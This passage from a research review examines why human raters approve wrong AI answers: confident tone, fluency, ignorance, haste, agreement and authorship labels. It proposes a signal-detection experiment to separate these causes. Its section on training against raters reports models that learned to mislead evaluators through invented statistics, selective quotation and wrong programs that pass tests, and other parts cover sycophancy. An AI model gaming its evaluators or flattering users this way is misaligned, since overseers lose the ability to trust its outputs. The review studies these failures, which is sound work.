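**Pay per item.** Paying raters a fixed sum per item gives them a reason to hurry, which should strengthen the effect. In the capital-city games, people could choose to look up an answer with one click, without losing points or having to do the lookup. The 90% figure for hedged answers therefore measures how often people thought an answer needed checking. Raters paid per item would have to check answers on unpaid time, so they would presumably do it less often.

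Steyvers and colleagues' participants were in a similar position to raters. They earned a fixed $8 or $5, about $12 an hour, which works out to a minute or less per answer. Their poor scores may therefore carry over to raters, though participants earned no more for taking longer, and the experimenters told them not to look up the short answers.

Seeing two answers instead of one could make a rater either less or more likely to misjudge. If the answers contradict each other, the rater can tell that at least one is wrong, and people in Kim and colleagues' study did react to contradictions. One of them saw ChatGPT change the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a rater who can't find out but has to choose may pick the one that sounds more confident. A user in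 the same position can decline to rely on either answer.

The slight penalty on hedges in the preference data is weak evidence that tone influences raters less when they compare answers than when they judge one alone. Measuring the effect of comparison would require an experiment that shows some raters a single answer and others the same answer beside another one.

**Not learning who was right** should strengthen the effect of confidence, as it did in Sah and colleagues' study. This is the best-supported of the five differences. In the capital-city game with five confident errors, people who learned the outcome of every round became warier of confident answers.

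Ordinary users get less feedback than those players did. Someone who asks a chatbot for an oven temperature will find out that evening whether it was right, but someone who asks when a medieval king died probably never will. On questions like that, a user has no better chance than a rater of learning that a confident answer was wrong.

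## How can these causes be told apart from ignorance, haste and other biases?

A rater who approves a wrong answer that sounds confident may have trusted its tone. But she may also know nothing about the subject, have no time to check, prefer long answers, already believe the claim, or like the answer for some unrelated reason. All of these produce the same rating, so an experiment can show that tone or ease of reading caused the error only if it holds the other factors constant. Most experiments on raters haven't done this.

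### Knowledge and time

Knowing the subject helps less than one might expect. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists judge claims in long research reports by AI agents. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, then chose the three reports they felt surest about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, most of them real sentences with an error added by the researchers, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing the hidden tests, and they judged 60.8% of these tests correctly.

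Four in five of the tests contained an error. If the score counted only whether a specialist called a claim supported or not, the specialists let through at least 24% of the errors, even on the assumption that they also misjudged every true claim:

$$\frac{0.392 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.24$$

If the specialists made no mistakes on the true claims, they missed 49% of the false ones. The study had no non-experts, so it can't show how much the specialists' knowledge helped, but even people who know the field and have a reason to try evidently miss errors. Huang and colleagues blame the labour of checking, since a single claim in such a report can take hours.

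Haste is hard to separate from inexperience. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people on Prolific to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using online research. Raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, which drew on the same pool of raters. The researchers credit practice for the gain. But the average pace also fell from 25.2 ratings an hour to 13.0, though the later figure includes raters with AI assistance, who may work at a different speed. Practice, extra time or both could explain the gain.

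### Length, agreement and first impressions

The best evidence on length comes from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on chatbot users, in which longer explanations made people more trusting but no better at judging. Length is a serious alternative explanation for the results of Hosking and colleagues' tone experiment, because the cautious answers were also shorter. It is an unlikely explanation for the results of Park and colleagues' experiment, where the versions were almost equally long.

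Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from all the features at once:

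$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are alike, and *α* is the weight of that feature. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was always among the strongest predictors, but assertiveness was stronger in some reruns of the analysis. Agreement and tone are therefore competing explanations with effects of about the same size in the same data.

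Zhou and colleagues found that strengtheners were slightly rarer in chosen texts, in a collection that included Anthropic's data. That doesn't have to conflict with the result from Sharma and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 which answer was written in a "confident, commanding, or forceful" way. A plain statement can fit that description without strengtheners.

The beliefs in this analysis are the ones in the user's request, and the rater may not share them. This is clearest in Sharma and colleagues' second test, where the crowdworkers explicitly did not play the user. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user states one. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and one that convincingly agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The agreeing answer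 was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so this was close to a worst case. The result shows that outsiders can fall for a persuasive falsehood, which is closer to ignorance than to favoring one's own opinions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer in three preference datasets was. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other.

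| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by website visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Part of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5, +14.2 and +4.1 points. For invalid moral claims, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends on the voters and their instructions.

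None of these analyses recorded what the raters believed. An experiment on agreement would need to record this, because a rater who already believes a false claim will accept it whatever its tone.

The halo effect is another possible explanation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), following Thorndike and later Nisbett and Wilson, describes it as an overall judgment that influences judgments of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues' decoys are the clearest demonstration of it with raters. A halo could also have led raters to mark more factual errors in cautious answers, but it should then have led them to mark more contradictions, irrelevant material and bad formatting too, and tone made no significant difference to those. A halo therefore probably explains only a small part of that result.

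### Labels that say who wrote the text

Raters may judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but participants saw one of four authorship labels or none. They rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

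| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. Unlabeled comments were rated much like those with an AI label, so the human labels seem to have made people less critical, while the AI label seems to have had little effect. People who saw the human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner.

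This is the best-controlled demonstration that something other than the text can keep raters from noticing its faults, since tone, ease of reading and length were identical. The effect probably explains little about ordinary rating, because raters usually know that every answer comes from a model. Experimenters who compare human and model text do need to control for it.

### What training against raters changed

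Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on a stand-in for human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students by their own account, had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

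| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions; a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions; a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Ignorant raters guessing between the two options would have been wrong about 50% of the time, so the arguments must have drawn people towards wrong answers.

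Haste doesn't explain the increase, because the time limits were the same before and after training. Raters used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The effect may still depend on a short time limit. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the raters' skill, and they list not varying skill as a limitation.

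People often cite this study, correctly, as evidence that RLHF teaches models to sound convincing, but it can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of content, because training changed both. The trained model invented more believable statistics and quoted passages selectively. It also stuck to one line of argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. A rater who accepts an invented statistic is misled by false evidence, and might be misled just as much if it were stated hesitantly.

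Tone is an even less likely explanation for the programming result, because the training reward came from automatic tests, not human preferences. The trained model's wrong programs passed all the tests that raters wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. If raters had accepted programs because they were easy to process, they should have accepted these less often. Raters seem instead to have given up on following the logic and relied on their tests.

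Any study that compares a model before and after RLHF has trouble separating these causes, because training can change evidence, logic, length and tone together. Wen and colleagues mention work by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site learned to write long answers of lower quality.

### A lenient rater or a poor one?

Even when an experiment changes only the tone, raters may mark fewer errors either because they are worse at telling wrong answers from right ones (lower sensitivity) or because they require more evidence before marking an error (a shifted criterion).

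The remedy depends on whether a confident tone only makes raters more lenient or makes errors harder to see. According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), changing the payoffs in experiments on people shifts their criterion (how readily they call something an error) but not their sensitivity (how well they tell errors from correct work). Paying raters more for each error caught could therefore offset leniency, but if errors are harder to see, it would mostly produce more false alarms.

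Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a rater flags as wrong, and *F* the share of right answers that she flags by mistake. With *z* as before, the two measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A higher *c* means that she flags less of everything.

In an invented example, a rater judges 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are right. When the tone is plain she flags 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, so *H* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.10:

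$$d' = 0.25 - (-1.28) = 1.53, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.25 - 1.28) \approx 0.51$$

When the same answers sound confident, she flags 8 wrong ones and 4 right ones. *H* is then 0.40 and *F* is 0.05, which gives a *d′* of 1.39 and a *c* of 0.95. Her sensitivity has fallen slightly and her criterion has risen a lot, so she has mainly become more lenient.

She judges 84 answers correctly in both cases, because she misses four more errors but raises four fewer false alarms. A study that reported only accuracy would find no effect of tone, although the number of wrong answers she passed rose from 8 to 12.

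Reporting only the total number of flags is no better, because very different raters could produce the same fall from 20 to 12.

| Invented rater | Wrong answers flagged, of 20 | Right answers flagged, of 80 | Total | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tone | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Confident tone, as above | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Confident tone, errors harder to see | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
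| Confident tone, fewer false alarms | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2.74 | 1.13 |

In the last row, the confident tone has made the rater better. (That row adds half a flag to each count and one answer to each total, a standard correction given in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), because a share of zero has no finite *z*.) Hosking and colleagues' error rates and Park and colleagues' rates for each tone are totals of this kind. Separating the two measures requires separate counts for right and wrong answers in each tone.

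Telling these causes apart also takes many answers. With 20 wrong and 80 right answers per tone, the standard error of the difference in *d′* is about 0.5, several times the difference of 0.14 in the example. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 25 times as many judgments.

When raters choose between two answers, leniency towards both does not affect the choice, so the criterion (*c*) reflects only a tendency to pick the first or the second answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses *c* this way for people who guessed which of two answers came from an AI.

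### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would start with claims that can be checked and make a true and a false version of each. Huang and colleagues' method of changing one detail in a sentence known to be true suits this, because it takes much less work than finding a natural error. Each version would appear in three tones (hedged, plain and confident) and in easy-to-read and hard-to-read forms, which makes twelve texts per claim. All twelve should have the same length, evidence and formatting. Each rater would see a given claim only once.

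Complicated wording can also suggest expertise, so some of the texts should be made harder to read by changing only their display, as in the experiment by Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman. After each judgment, raters would answer the questions proposed earlier about how easy the text felt to read and how expert the writer seemed.

Cardiologists and tax lawyers could both rate answers about hearts and about taxes. Every rater would be an expert on half of the answers and a layperson on the other half, so differences between people in care or intelligence would cancel out. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would have three minutes per answer. The rest would be paid by the hour and have as long as they liked, and the website would record what they looked up.

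The researchers would also need to know what raters believed beforehand. Asking raters whether a false claim is true could make it seem truer when they see it again, because of the illusory truth effect. An open question, such as "In what year was the Peace of Westphalia signed?", avoids this because it doesn't state the claim.

The accounts make different predictions. In the table, "more lenient" means a higher *c*, with fewer flags on right and wrong answers alike.

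| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Confidence heuristic | Raters are more lenient towards plain answers than hedged ones, and more lenient still towards confident ones, mostly outside their own subject |
| Dislike of doubt only | Raters are more lenient towards plain answers than hedged ones, and confident wording adds nothing |
| Processing fluency | Raters are more lenient towards easy text, and their reports of felt ease account for it; tone matters only if it changes felt ease |
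| Ignorance | Sensitivity is higher on the rater's own subject, whatever the tone or ease |
| Haste | Sensitivity is higher with ample time, whatever the tone or ease |
| Agreement | Flags follow what the rater already believed |
| Halo effect | Tone also changes marks for formatting and relevance |

Several of these causes could operate together. If tone affects only raters with three minutes, then the confidence heuristic does harm only when raters are rushed, and more time would fix the problem. But raters with ample time may spend it looking up the hedged answers, since people in Sah and colleagues' study were less likely to buy feedback on a confident adviser. The raters' sensitivity would then improve for hedged answers and stay the same for confident ones.

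Easy text may also make false claims easier to recognise. Raters' sensitivity to errors would then rise even as they became more lenient, and the two effects could offset each other in a simple count of missed errors.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) might show whether people who missed an error ever noticed it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded the EEG of 27 people as they read model text with and without invented content. The signals for invented and accurate words differed only when the reader recognised the invention. This suggests that people who missed an error mostly failed to register it, rather than noticing something odd and letting it pass. But EEG is noisy, the sample was small, and finding no measurable difference is weak evidence that the brain registered nothing. The study also didn't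 vary the tone of the text.

### Which remedies have worked with raters?

The strongest result for expertise comes from a study in which experts had help finding evidence. Huang and colleagues' specialists started at 60.8% accuracy. In later rounds, AI agents challenged the existing verdicts and submitted evidence, and the specialists decided whether each challenge was better supported than the verdict. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden tests was 90.9%. The agents also improved from round to round, and no non-experts did the same job, so the gain can't be credited to expertise alone, but it suggests that experts are much better at judging evidence than at finding it.

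How researchers establish expertise also matters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, and the others scored 69.0%. Students recruited locally for pilot testing scored 80.8%. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* suggests that Prolific's question about English expertise didn't make clear that it was about linguistics.

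Ratings also depend on how closely a rater's expertise fits the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared near-experts' and deep experts' ratings of long answers. Closer expertise raised agreement with an automated judge about relevance from 43.3% to 54.7%, but barely affected two other measures. Because agreement with an automated judge isn't accuracy, this shows only that expertise matters more for some criteria than for others.

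**More time** has little direct support. Wen and colleagues used fixed time limits, and Jain and colleagues' raters slowed down on their own while also gaining practice. An experiment could test the effect of time directly by randomly assigning raters to short or long limits, and it could reuse the sentences and planted errors from these studies.

Checking tools have been tested more thoroughly than anything else, and whether they help depends on their design. Jain and colleagues built an AI assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. They showed raters different parts of this output for 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, a significant gain. No version that included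 the assistant's verdict improved on working alone.

Seeing the assistant's verdict helped raters when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On sentences the assistant got wrong, raters who saw the verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters, while a bare verdict had no significant effect. Raters shown only the evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% accuracy on sentences the assistant got right, and did no worse on those it got wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

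The benefit didn't last into the third wave, when evidence made no significant difference to the more practised raters, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy. All these scores depend on labels from other, higher-quality human raters, who may share some of the same weaknesses. The sidebar of verified claims in Zhang and colleagues' experiment helped readers far more, but the researchers had supplied the right answers.

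Rewriting answers in a neutral tone would directly test for the confidence heuristic. Park and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this: participants reported more errors in neutral reasoning than in confident reasoning, though some of the extra reports may have been false alarms.

Removing hedges would also remove the information that they carried in the *Wrong with Confidence* tests. It might be better to remove only the strengtheners, which carried little information in Rathi and colleagues' tests of the two Llama models. Someone would also have to check the rewrite against the original, because a model can change the claims when it rewrites a text. In *Lost Before Translation*, the hedged passages became more assertive with repeated rewriting.
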